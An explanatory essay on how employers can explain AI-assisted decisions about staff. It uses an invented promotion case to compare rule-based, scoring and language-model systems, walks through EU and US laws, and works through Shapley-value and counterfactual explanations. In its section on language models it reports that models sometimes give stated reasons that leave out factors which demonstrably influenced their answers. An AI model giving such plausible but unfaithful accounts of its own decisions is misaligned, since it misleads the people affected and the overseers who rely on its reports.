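# Explaining AI decisions about employees, and the limits of explanation for large language models

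## Why employers are asked to explain AI decisions, and what an explanation is

Employers use software to help decide whom to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss. Some of this software applies fixed rules, and some computes a score from a person's record. Some uses large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can read a personnel file and write an assessment of it. Lawmakers, unions and researchers ask employers to explain these decisions so that somebody can be held responsible for them. An explanation is an account of what led to a particular decision, in a form its recipient can use. How hard it is to produce one depends a good deal on the kind of software.

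In an invented example, Nadia applies for promotion to team leader. She has eight years' experience and a 14-month gap in her career. Her employer runs her file through a system, and the system recommends against promoting her. A manager turns her down, and she asks why.

### Which decisions software now touches

According to a commentary in Social Europe, an online magazine on politics and work, algorithms now influence many decisions about employees, including task allocation, shifts, performance assessment, pay and disciplinary recommendations. They may also influence dismissals. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) quotes a court filing in which current and former Meta employees allege that the company used internal AI systems, including keystroke monitoring, to score and select people for layoffs. No court finding supports the allegation so far.

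The widest international figures come from *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about "algorithmic management", meaning software that fully or partly automates a manager's tasks. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

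Those numbers are easy to overinterpret because a firm counts as an adopter if it has just one of fifteen tools, including software that allocates work schedules or records working time. The tools need not involve AI, and none of them is for hiring or promotion. The tools closest to Nadia's case evaluate workers by setting targets, rewarding or sanctioning performance, or keeping a leaderboard. In Europe 35% of managers reported a tool of that kind and in Japan 11%, while American firms used tools of every type at rates averaging 90%. Across all six countries, fewer firms had software for sanctioning poor performance (14%) than for rewarding good performance (23%).

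In October 2026 the European Commission published a newer survey, this time of companies themselves. It was a Flash Eurobarometer, one of the EU's regular opinion polls, and covered small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies. *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that 42% already use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times) reports that, among companies already using the tools, 47% use them for customer service, the most common use, and 36% for monitoring performance and productivity. On that reading, about 15% of all the companies monitor performance this way. EUbusiness presents the 47% and 36% as shares of all the companies interviewed, which cannot be right, since only 42% use the tools at all.

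Most of the companies (90%) said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. But a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it could truthfully say that a person makes the decisions. Nearly half of employers (49%) said they do not trust such systems for decisions about staff.

Employees report much less algorithmic management than managers do. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which draws on a 2024 survey of working conditions, found that 19% of EU employees say a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one sets their hours. Part of the difference arises because a firm counts as an adopter if it uses even one tool anywhere. Some employees may also not know that a program is involved. None of these figures isolates promotions or separates language models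 from simpler software, so they don't show how common cases like Nadia's are.

### Accountability, and five uses for an explanation

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to give reasons for a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. In Nadia's case, the employer must give the reasons, Nadia can question them, and an appeals panel or a court may be able to impose consequences. The software cannot take the employer's place, because nobody can hold a program to a duty or penalise it for failing to meet it.

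An explanation therefore provides only part of accountability, and managers seem to distinguish the two. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers whose firms use the tools said unclear accountability for wrong decisions was a problem, and 27% said the same about being unable to follow the tool's logic. A firm could fix either problem without fixing the other.

Demand for explanations is broad outside management. In Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), 75% of Europeans supported rules to ensure transparency in human resources management. In *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, welcomes the recommendation that firms tell workers how to seek an explanation. But people want explanations for at least five different purposes, which require different information.

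One is finding errors. Suppose Nadia spent those 14 months at a sister company and the personnel database shows them as a gap. To discover this, she needs to see the data the system received about her and where each entry came from. Someone also needs enough detail about the processing to notice when the system mishandles a correct entry. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market* that when workers or their representatives can see how a system reached a decision, they can more easily identify the cause of a wrongful one and who is responsible for it.

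Nadia needs more than that to contest the decision. The record may be accurate, and she may still think that a career gap is no reason to keep anyone from leading a team. To argue this, she needs to know the criteria and roughly how much each one counted. She also needs to know who can change the outcome, and she needs all this information before the post goes to somebody else. The OECD's AI Principles, which Salvi del Pero and Verhagen reproduce, ask for "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" behind a decision, so that the people it harms can challenge it.

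Detecting discrimination usually requires information about other people. If the system used Nadia's sex directly, a full account of her own case would reveal it. More often, the system uses a factor that looks neutral, such as career gaps. Gaps are more common among women who have had children, so a penalty for them can hold women back without any mention of sex. To detect this, an investigator needs promotion rates for men and women, with and without gaps, and a comparison of applicants whose records are otherwise alike. Nadia doesn't have those records, but her employer does. The Meta filing makes a similar claim, that the system disadvantaged people on leave, including maternity leave.

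An explanation can also help Nadia with her next application. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When You Reject People, Tell Them Why* observes that without reasons, a result feels arbitrary to candidates and they can learn nothing from it. To prepare for another attempt, Nadia needs to know which factors she can change, how large a change would be enough, and whether the employer will still be using the same system when she applies again.

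The last purpose is to treat Nadia as someone to whom the employer owes reasons. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, tie the need to understand decisions about oneself to human autonomy. On this view, Nadia is entitled to reasons even if the decision was correct and she could do nothing to change it. She needs a statement about her case that a person at the company is prepared to take responsibility for. A printout of numbers would not be enough, however accurate. This purpose is harder to test than the others because no later event shows whether the employer has met it, but it explains why people object to an unexplained decision that went in their favour.

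One sentence rarely serves all five purposes. If Nadia is told "Your career gap counted against you," she can check a fact and dispute a criterion, but she cannot tell what would be enough next time or compare her case with anyone else's.

### What an explanation is not

Employers can answer Nadia's question with something that resembles an explanation. The company might tell her that its system considers experience, appraisals and continuity of service, and that it has performed well in tests. This describes the system in general, and the company could give the same answer, word for word, to a colleague who got the promotion.

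An employer can learn little about one person from a system's test results, though they are a particularly tempting substitute for an explanation. Kieser and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined system that predicts which students will fail a physics exam. Tested on 1,000 students, it classifies 930 correctly, an accuracy of 93%. But of the 80 students it predicts will fail, only 30 do, or 37.5%, so a student with a "fail" prediction is more likely to pass than fail. The 37.5% is also an average over those 80 students, whereas a teacher deciding about one of them wants to know how certain the system was in that case.

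The company might instead say that team leaders need recent, unbroken experience. This is a justification, an argument that the decision was right. Even a good justification may have played no part in the decision, and an accurate explanation may reveal a reason that nobody at the company would want to defend. Accountability requires both an explanation and a justification, because Nadia cannot judge whether the company's defence is relevant until she knows the actual reasons for the decision.

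Even an explanation of what happened in Nadia's own case may be false. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports the factors that influenced the output, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the system writes that Nadia has "limited experience of leading projects". The manager sees only two projects in her file and agrees. Then someone deletes only the career gap from the file and runs the system again repeatedly. It now recommends her nearly every time. The number of projects has not changed, so it cannot account for the difference. The gap was decisive, so the explanation was plausible but not faithful.

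The MIT Sloan article claims that "any explanation is better than no explanation". This seems wrong in Nadia's case. Without an explanation, she would know that she didn't understand the decision. The plausible explanation might lead her to spend a year collecting projects, and she would have no reason to suspect that the company had counted a period of leave against her.

### How three kinds of system reach a decision about Nadia

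Suppose the software applies a rule, set by the company in advance, that nobody with a break of more than 12 months in the past five years may become a team leader. It finds that Nadia's longest break in that period was 14 months and rejects her. The explanation is the rule and the length of her break. Anyone can repeat the steps by hand, which Kieser and colleagues, following the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, call simulatability.

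*A scoring model.* This is a model that turns a fixed list of recorded facts about a person into a number or category. A very simple one might give 5 points for each year of experience and 10 for each point on the last appraisal, and take off 1 for each month of career gap. Nadia's appraisal was 4 out of 5, so the calculation runs:

(8 × 5) + (4 × 10) − (14 × 1) = 66

She falls short of the pass mark of 70, but would have scored 80 without the gap. People choose the criterion in a rule, whereas a developer has usually fitted the weights in a model like this one to records of earlier promotions. If managers used to hold gaps against people, the fitted weights are likely to penalize gaps too. A model with three inputs is still simulatable. A model with several hundred inputs whose effects depend on each other is not simulatable in practice, though the inputs are still a fixed list that an analyst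 can vary one at a time.

*A large language model* has no fixed list of inputs. The company gives it Nadia's CV, her appraisals, perhaps a reference, and an instruction to answer yes or no and then give a reason. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into numbers. The model passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic, using weights set in training, often billions of them. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. Say that "No" gets 0.58 and "Yes" gets 0.39, with the remainder spread over all the other tokens.

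The program then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling. This time it draws "No", adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back in to get new probabilities for the next draw. It repeats this until it draws a marker that ends the answer. With the figures above, about four runs in ten on the same file would have begun with "Yes". An operator can instead have the program always take the most probable token, which makes the answer more repeatable but doesn't change how close Nadia's case was.

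The career gap has no separate weight that somebody could look up. The gap, the wording of the reference and the order of the documents all go into the same calculation, and any of them can change how likely the model is to answer "No" or "Yes". An engineer with full access can print out every number involved and still be unable to say which part of the file mattered.

The model then writes its stated reason, the justification that accompanies its decision, by the same process of drawing one token after another. Because "No" is now part of the text, the model produces words that are likely to follow both the file and that verdict. Training on human writing makes these words resemble what a manager would say, so they are usually plausible. They may also be faithful, but nothing in the procedure ensures that they include whatever made "No" more probable, and researchers have found that models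 sometimes omit factors that demonstrably influenced their answers. If the company asks for the reason before the verdict, the model computes the verdict from text that includes the reason. The reason may well influence the verdict, but so may the rest of Nadia's file, including the 14 months.

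## Working out which explanation the law requires

If the system's stated reason leaves out Nadia's 14 months, her manager may never notice. Whether her employer has broken the law depends on where she works, what kind of decision it was and how much of it the software made. Three European laws and two American ones matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data in the EU, the AI Act sets the EU's rules for artificial intelligence, and the Platform Work Directive protects people who get work through apps, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Colorado's SB 26-189 and California's SB 947 have passed but don't apply yet.

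An employer can ask the same four questions under each law: whether the system played a large enough part in the decision, what the worker must learn about it, when the worker must learn it, and who can act if the employer refuses. Asking them in this order makes sense because an employer whose system played too small a part usually owes nothing further under that law.

### How much of the decision was the system's

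Article 22 of the GDPR has the narrowest scope, covering only a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h) covers "at least" these decisions. A worker could argue that it covers others too, but can be sure of it only for these.

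An employer might try to avoid the word "solely" in Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. The EU's highest court made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a score can itself be the automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA produced the score and another company acted on it, whereas Nadia's employer does both. The reasoning probably also applies to a manager who approves whatever the system recommends, because guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities already treat token human involvement as no involvement. Dutch judges faced the same issue in cases that Uber and Ola drivers brought. But Article 22 does not apply if a manager really does weigh the case, and most companies in the Eurobarometer survey would claim that their managers do.

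Under California's law, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the result and must notify the employee (*SB 947*, 2026, final text as copied by the legislative tracker GovBuddy). The statute doesn't define "primarily", and lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect employers and employees to litigate its meaning.

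The threshold in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is much lower. The act applies when a system's output "materially influences" an employment decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. The Platform Work Directive is broader still, covering any decision that an automated system takes or supports. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an employer takes "on the basis of" a system's output, and no court has yet decided how strong that connection must be.

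Suppose Nadia's manager reads her whole file, finds the decision close and lets the system's recommendation tip it. A person made the decision, so Article 22 does not apply. The manager has probably not relied "primarily" on the system either. But the recommendation changed the outcome, which is enough in Colorado and would be enough under the Directive if Nadia were a courier. Article 86 probably covers the decision for the same reason.

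Language models also make it harder to tell whether Colorado's act applies. The act excludes tools that people use "solely" to summarise, organise, draft or present information for human review. A recommendation against promoting Nadia is plainly more than a summary. But if the employer asks only for a one-page digest of her file, without a verdict, the digest might still describe her as having "limited experience of leading projects". That is a conclusion the model has drawn about her, and it may decide the matter even though the employer can call the document a summary. One of the act's exclusions for summaries applies only if the system produces no inference that materially influences the outcome, but another, in the definition of the technology itself, lacks that condition. Colorado's attorney general can issue rules on what counts as material influence, and this would be a good case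 for them to settle.

### What the European court requires of an explanation

Of the five laws, only the GDPR has a detailed ruling on what an explanation must contain. The Court of Justice of the European Union issued that ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that rated her credit standing as very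 good, which didn't match the assessment that led to the refusal.

An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR. When CK tried to enforce that decision, the City of Vienna refused, saying the company had already told her enough, even though it had added nothing since the ruling. She then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert concluded that it had to give her at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also called for a list of scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

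The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether CK was entitled to so much. The Court of Justice answered that she has a genuine right to an explanation, and that it must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The word "actually" means that if the company had produced one result for CK and another for the phone operator, it had to explain how it arrived at the one used in the decision. The Court is asking for a faithful explanation, though it does not use the word "faithful". A general account of how a system is supposed to work would not be enough, nor would a convincing reason that played no part in the decision.

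The Court did not accept the expert's view that the formula should be part of the minimum. The GDPR requires information to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and it held that an employer or other data user does not meet this requirement by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail. The person must be able to understand which of her data went into the decision. The formula for Nadia's three-input scoring model is short enough to be a decent explanation in itself, but the equivalent for a language model would be billions of weights, from which she would learn nothing.

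The Court added that complexity does not relieve anyone of the duty to explain. An employer can't reply that its language model is too complicated for anyone to say what mattered. It also can't refer Nadia to the vendor, because the duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. But the case concerned credit scores, which are calculated from a list of factors, and the judgment contains no method for finding out which principles a language model actually applied.

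The judgment does suggest that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which change in the input would have changed the decision. Nadia scored 66 against a pass mark of 70, losing one point for each month of her gap. She would have scored 70 with a gap of ten months, or 71 with nine years' experience instead of eight.

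Both statements are true, and an employer could choose between them. If Nadia hears only that one more year would have been enough, the counterfactual is correct, but she still doesn't know that her career gap lowered her score by 14 points. The Court said only that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficient, so an employer shouldn't assume that any single counterfactual will do. It still has to describe the principles it applied, including the deduction for career gaps.

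The Court held that a controller cannot use trade secrecy to refuse any explanation at all. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR precludes a rule like Austria's, which as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

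Under this arrangement, Nadia can read the account she receives but may not be able to verify it. The Vienna expert wanted CK to be able to check the company's answer against other people's scores. Under the judgment, such data go to the authority or the court, which may or may not pass them on. CK's own case shows the risk, since the score she received bore no relation to the refusal.

### Data, roles and reasons

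The other four laws ask for different things, and two of them ask for a good deal less.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, the worker can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The second requirement is less demanding than it looks, because the decision is the employer's. An employer might list experience and appraisals as the main elements and add that the system made a recommendation, without explaining why the system recommended what it did. A court could close this gap by requiring an explanation of the elements that actually counted, as under the GDPR, but Article 86 does not contain the word "actually".

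Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive entitles a worker to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and to a contact person to discuss it with. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks.

Colorado's law requires an employer, after an adverse decision, to describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. The worker can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types, categories and sources of the personal data. These provisions do not require the employer to disclose which factors counted against the worker. The 2024 act that this law replaced would have required the employer to give the "principal reason or reasons" for the decision, but the legislature dropped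 those words.

The new act does mention the principal factors behind an output, but as something the human reviewer must be able to understand. The worker can ask for a human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Argento, Gordon and Wang suggest in *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers* that an employer may have a reasonable argument against offering reviews if their cost would make the technology not worth adopting. If courts accept that argument, the employers that save the most by removing people from decisions will have the strongest grounds for refusing human review.

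Colorado also treats trade secrets differently than Europe does. An employer may withhold a trade secret if it tells the worker that it is withholding something. The act does not provide for an authority or court to examine the information first and decide whether the trade secret claim is justified.

California's SB 947 requires the least explanation. If an employer disciplines or dismisses an employee primarily on the output of an automated decision system (ADS), the employee can ask for "a meaningful, objective description of the employee's own data used by the ADS". An employer that dismissed a support agent over a productivity score could tell her that the system used her logged hours, the number of requests she closed and her customer ratings from January to June. This is a meaningful, objective description of her data, but it leaves out whether the ratings counted for a tenth of the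 score or nearly all of it, so she cannot tell why she lost her job.

She may not even be able to find a mistake in the record. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), earlier versions of the bill would have given workers a copy of their own data for the most recent 12 months. The legislature replaced the copy with a description. With a copy, the agent could see that the system had recorded her week of sick leave as a week without work, which a description such as "logged hours from January to June" would not reveal.

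The written notice that the employer must send her adds little on this point. It must state that the employer relied primarily on a system, that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, whom she can contact, and that the employer may not retaliate. Corroboration also has a loose meaning, since the reviewer may use the data behind the output or "other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as peer reviews or witness interviews. A reviewer could thus confirm the dismissal on grounds that played no part in the system's output. Those grounds might justify the dismissal, but they would not explain how the system singled out the agent.

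### When the duties begin, and whether Europe postponed them

The GDPR already applies. An employer has one month to answer a request, and can extend this by two months if the request is complex. It must also tell people about automated decisions of this kind when it collects their data. In Colorado, the duties cover decisions made from 1 January 2027. The employer must give notice before it uses the system, and has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe what happened. In California, from 1 July 2027, the employer must give notice with the decision, but the statute sets no deadline for the description of the data. The team leader's post could be filled while Nadia waits, because neither the GDPR nor the Colorado act obliges an employer to hold it open.

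It is harder to say when the AI Act applies, because the EU changed its timetable this summer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain the main duties for "high-risk" systems. For the systems listed in Annex III of the act, which include AI used in employment, the new date is 2 December 2027. The omnibus does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and contains the right to an explanation. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the act's remaining provisions apply. On paper, then, the right to an explanation already exists.

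In practice, Article 86 may not help anyone yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk, Article 6, is in the postponed part. An employer could argue that no employment system will be high-risk until December 2027. A worker could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and that lawmakers who had just rewritten the timetable could have postponed Article 86 too.

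Article 111(2), which the omnibus rewrote, is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system entered service before the new date in December 2027, "this Regulation" applies to its private operators only if its design changes significantly from that date on. "This Regulation" apparently includes Article 86. Read literally, Article 86 therefore binds no private employer before December 2027, and a company that installs a system in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it may never owe an explanation under that article. For systems intended for public authorities, the omnibus sets a final compliance date of 2 August 2030.

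A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because it is evidently meant to spare companies from rebuilding products already on the market, and answering an employee's question is a different kind of burden. Still, anyone who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 will probably face this argument. They may also not know they have a reason to invoke it, because the duty to tell people that such a system helped make a decision about them is in Article 26, which the omnibus did postpone.

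The omnibus did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. Apart from the AI Act, it amends only the EU's regulations on aviation safety and machinery. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate bill in November 2025, so an employer should check that bill's status before relying on the current text.

The Platform Work Directive binds member states, so a courier generally can't invoke it against a private company until the state has transposed it, meaning written it into national law. The deadline is 2 December 2026, and as of early October some states look likely to miss it. In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, Szabová (2026) described progress across the EU as slow in August and expected the main Czech provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late. According to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform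 Work Directive (update)* (2026), Germany's government was still drafting its law in May and had no plans to extend it beyond platform work. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reports that Hungary had not taken any steps at the time of writing.

### Who can act when an employer refuses

The five laws differ on enforcement as much as they do on content.

Workers have the strongest position under the GDPR. Nadia could complain to the data protection authority, go to court herself and claim compensation. Fines for violating her rights can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The process can be slow, however. CK won in 2019, and in 2025 the courts were still working out what she was entitled to read. Under the Directive, data protection authorities also supervise platforms' automated systems where data protection is concerned, and workers must have access to national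 dispute procedures.

Under the AI Act, anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also checks product safety. Article 86 is not among the provisions whose violation can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Member states must set the penalties for other infringements, so the penalty for refusing to explain a decision may depend on the country.

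In Colorado only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. If a violation can be fixed, the employer normally gets 60 days to fix it. Otherwise it risks a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation, a figure Argento and colleagues calculate from the state's consumer protection law. The legislature gave the department of law $46,190 to implement the act in its first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. That is two days a week, too little time to investigate many refused promotions. Workers keep their existing right to sue for discrimination, and sending all the required notices gives an employer no defence.

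California relies on its Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to enforce SB 947, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. The legislature removed an earlier provision that would have let workers sue for damages. Employees may still be able to sue for penalties on the state's behalf under the Private Attorneys General Act, but they cannot recover lost wages under SB 947, according to another article in the National Law Review. The law does help workers by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Because "primarily" is vague, this burden could decide many cases.

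| Law | Which decisions it covers | What the worker can learn | Timing | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | In force; one month to answer, with a possible extension of two | Data protection authorities; the worker, in court |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally since 2 August 2026, but Article 111(2) may delay or prevent its effect; no deadline to answer | Market surveillance authorities; penalties vary by country |
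| Platform Work Directive | Decisions about platform workers that a system takes or supports | An explanation; written reasons for serious decisions | States must transpose it by 2 December 2026; written reasons due by the day the decision takes effect | Data protection authorities; national procedures and courts |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Employment decisions that a system materially influences | The system's role; on request, its name and the types and sources of data | Decisions from 1 January 2027; 30 days to send the notice | Attorney general only |
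| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal that rest primarily on a system | That the employer relied on a system; on request, a description of their own data | From 1 July 2027; notice arrives with the decision | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

### Nadia's promotion under the five laws

Suppose Nadia works for a private company in Vienna and receives her rejection in October 2026. Whether the GDPR entitles her to an explanation depends on what her manager did. If the manager approved the recommendation without reading it, she has a strong case that the decision was automated, and the employer must also show that it had legal grounds for automating it. If the manager weighed her whole record and reached an independent view, she probably has no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

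Nadia's case falls somewhere in between, because the manager checked the system's stated reason against her file and agreed with it. The employer will call this a human decision. Nadia can reply that the manager checked only that reason and never considered what else might have produced the recommendation. A court could accept either argument.

Even if she loses that argument, she can obtain a copy of her personal data under the rest of Article 15. In CK's case, the Court treated a credit profile that a company generates about someone as data that person can obtain. By the same reasoning, Nadia can probably get the system's recommendation, its written assessment of her, and the record of a 14-month gap. If she spent those months at a sister company, she would discover the error from that record.

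Article 86 suits her case better than the GDPR does, because it allows for a human decision-maker and Annex III lists systems for deciding on promotions. She would have to regard the refusal as harming her fundamental rights, and unequal treatment of women with career gaps would qualify. But because her employer already uses the system, Article 111(2) is an obstacle, and may remain one after December 2027. The Platform Work Directive doesn't cover her, since her employer is not a platform.

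In California, SB 947 would not cover her either, whatever the date, because turning someone down for promotion is neither discipline nor dismissal. The state's privacy law might help her. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, that law separately provides for rules on access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and SB 947 leaves those rules in place for the businesses they cover.

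Colorado's act would probably cover the same rejection if it came after 1 January 2027. This is not certain, because the act refers to employment opportunities that create or may create an employment relationship, and Nadia already has one. But Argento and colleagues read it as covering internal as well as external hiring, and the act also mentions employees and decisions about compensation. The company would write to her within 30 days. It could tell her that she was not selected, that its system had recommended against her and that the manager had taken this into account. If she asked, she could learn the product's name and version, and that the data came from her CV, her appraisals and the personnel database. The company could provide everything on the statutory list without mentioning the career gap.

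## Explaining a scoring model

Somebody has to work out how much Nadia's career gap counted before an employer can tell her. This is easier with a scoring model than with a language model, but two sound methods can still give different figures for the same gap.

The simple model that gave Nadia 66 points took off one point for every month of gap, whoever the applicant was, so its weights already explained the result. Suppose the company now uses a more complex model, which nobody can read but the company's analyst can run. The pass mark is 50. The analyst runs it on four records that are identical except for experience and the gap:

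| | No gap | 14-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three years' experience | 40 | 30 |
| Eight years' experience | 55 | 35 |

Nadia has eight years' experience and a gap, so she scores 35 and fails. The gap lowers her score by 20 points, but it would lower the score of an applicant with three years' experience by only 10. Five extra years add 15 points for someone without a gap and 5 for someone with one. Because the effect of each factor depends on the other, it isn't obvious which single figure should describe the gap's effect.

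### Shapley values

A feature attribution method divides a model's output among the inputs that produced it. The best-known methods use Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapts Shapley values into a method called SHAP, which treats the inputs as the players and the output as the winnings.

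The analyst needs someone to compare Nadia with, and picks the applicant with three years' experience and no gap, who scores 40. The analyst then turns this reference applicant into Nadia one fact at a time. Changing the experience first raises the score from 40 to 55 (+15), and adding the gap then lowers it to 35 (−20). In the opposite order, the gap lowers the score from 40 to 30 (−10), and the experience raises it to 35 (+5). There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value is the average of the two:

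Experience: (15 + 5) ÷ 2 = +10

Gap: (−20 − 10) ÷ 2 = −15

Together they make −5, which is how far Nadia falls short of the reference applicant.

With more factors, the average covers every possible order. The general formula for a factor *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of factors, *S* is any group of factors that doesn't include *i*, and |S| is the number of factors in *S*. The sum runs over all such groups. v(S) is the score of an applicant who has Nadia's values for the factors in *S* and the reference applicant's values for the rest, so the second bracket is the change in score from adding *i* to *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. With two factors, *S* is either empty or contains the other factor, and each case has a weight of one half.

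Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division has all three of the following properties. The values add up to the difference from the reference score. An absent factor gets a value of zero. If the model changes so that a factor contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its value doesn't fall.

An analyst could also take a shortcut by removing one factor at a time from Nadia's own record. Without the gap she would score 55, so the gap gets −20. With three years' experience instead of eight she would score 30, so experience gets +5. These figures add up to −15, although Nadia scores only 5 points below the reference applicant.

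The methods disagree because the two factors interact. If their separate effects on the reference applicant simply added up, Nadia would score 40 + 15 − 10 = 45. Her actual score is 10 points lower. The shortcut subtracts all 10 points from the effect of the gap and again from the effect of experience, whereas the Shapley calculation subtracts 5 from each. Neither method is mistaken, because the shortcut measures how Nadia's score would change if one fact about her were different, while the Shapley values divide the difference between her score and the reference applicant's between the two factors.

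A reader can easily confuse the two. Nadia would have scored 55 without the gap, but someone who sees −15 next to it may add 15 to her score and conclude that she would have just passed with 50.

### Choosing the reference applicant

The Shapley values also depend on which reference applicant the analyst picks. If the reference applicant has eight years' experience and no gap, Nadia's experience gets 0 and her gap gets −20. If the reference applicant has three years' experience and the same gap as Nadia, her experience gets +5 and her gap gets 0. An employer that wants to avoid discussing career gaps could choose the second comparison and accurately report that the gap made no difference to the result.

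Attributions for real models also depend on the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a finding by Sturmfels and colleagues that changing the reference can reverse the sign of most attributions for the same model and input. The paper argues that this is a failure only if researchers don't state their reference or if they present the result as the only correct one.

Disclosure alone wouldn't help Nadia much, though. The reference applicant with 40 points fails too, so the values +10 and −15 only explain why she scored lower than another applicant the company would have rejected. To answer her question about why she didn't get the job, the analyst should compare her with someone who passed, such as the applicant with eight years' experience and no gap. The whole difference then comes from the gap. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) similarly argue that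 attributions are contrasts with particular references and that analysts should choose references relevant to the question.

Most software compares a person with a sample of other people. Merrick and Taly show that one common version amounts to doing the calculation against each person in the sample and averaging the results. With a sample split evenly between the 40-point applicant and the 55-point applicant, Nadia's gap would get −17.5 and her experience +5. The company still has to choose the sample, and using all applicants will give different figures from using only successful ones.

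The explanation also depends on whether the analyst is explaining the score or the verdict. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and the reference is again the 40-point applicant, experience now gets +0.5 and the gap −0.5, so they look equally important. But among these four records, everyone with the gap fails whatever their experience, so the gap alone is enough to explain the verdict. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that in models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, a factor that appears in no minimal explanation of the result can even get a larger Shapley value than one that does.

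### Counterfactual explanations

Nadia could learn more from one sentence telling her that without the gap she would have scored 55 and passed. This is a counterfactual explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using these to explain automated decisions without describing the model's inner workings. Their example is a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000.

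A counterfactual doesn't require a reference applicant or averaging, and anyone who can run the model can check it with a single run. Wachter and colleagues wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. The EU's highest court has since suggested that this kind of information may be enough of an explanation in some cases.

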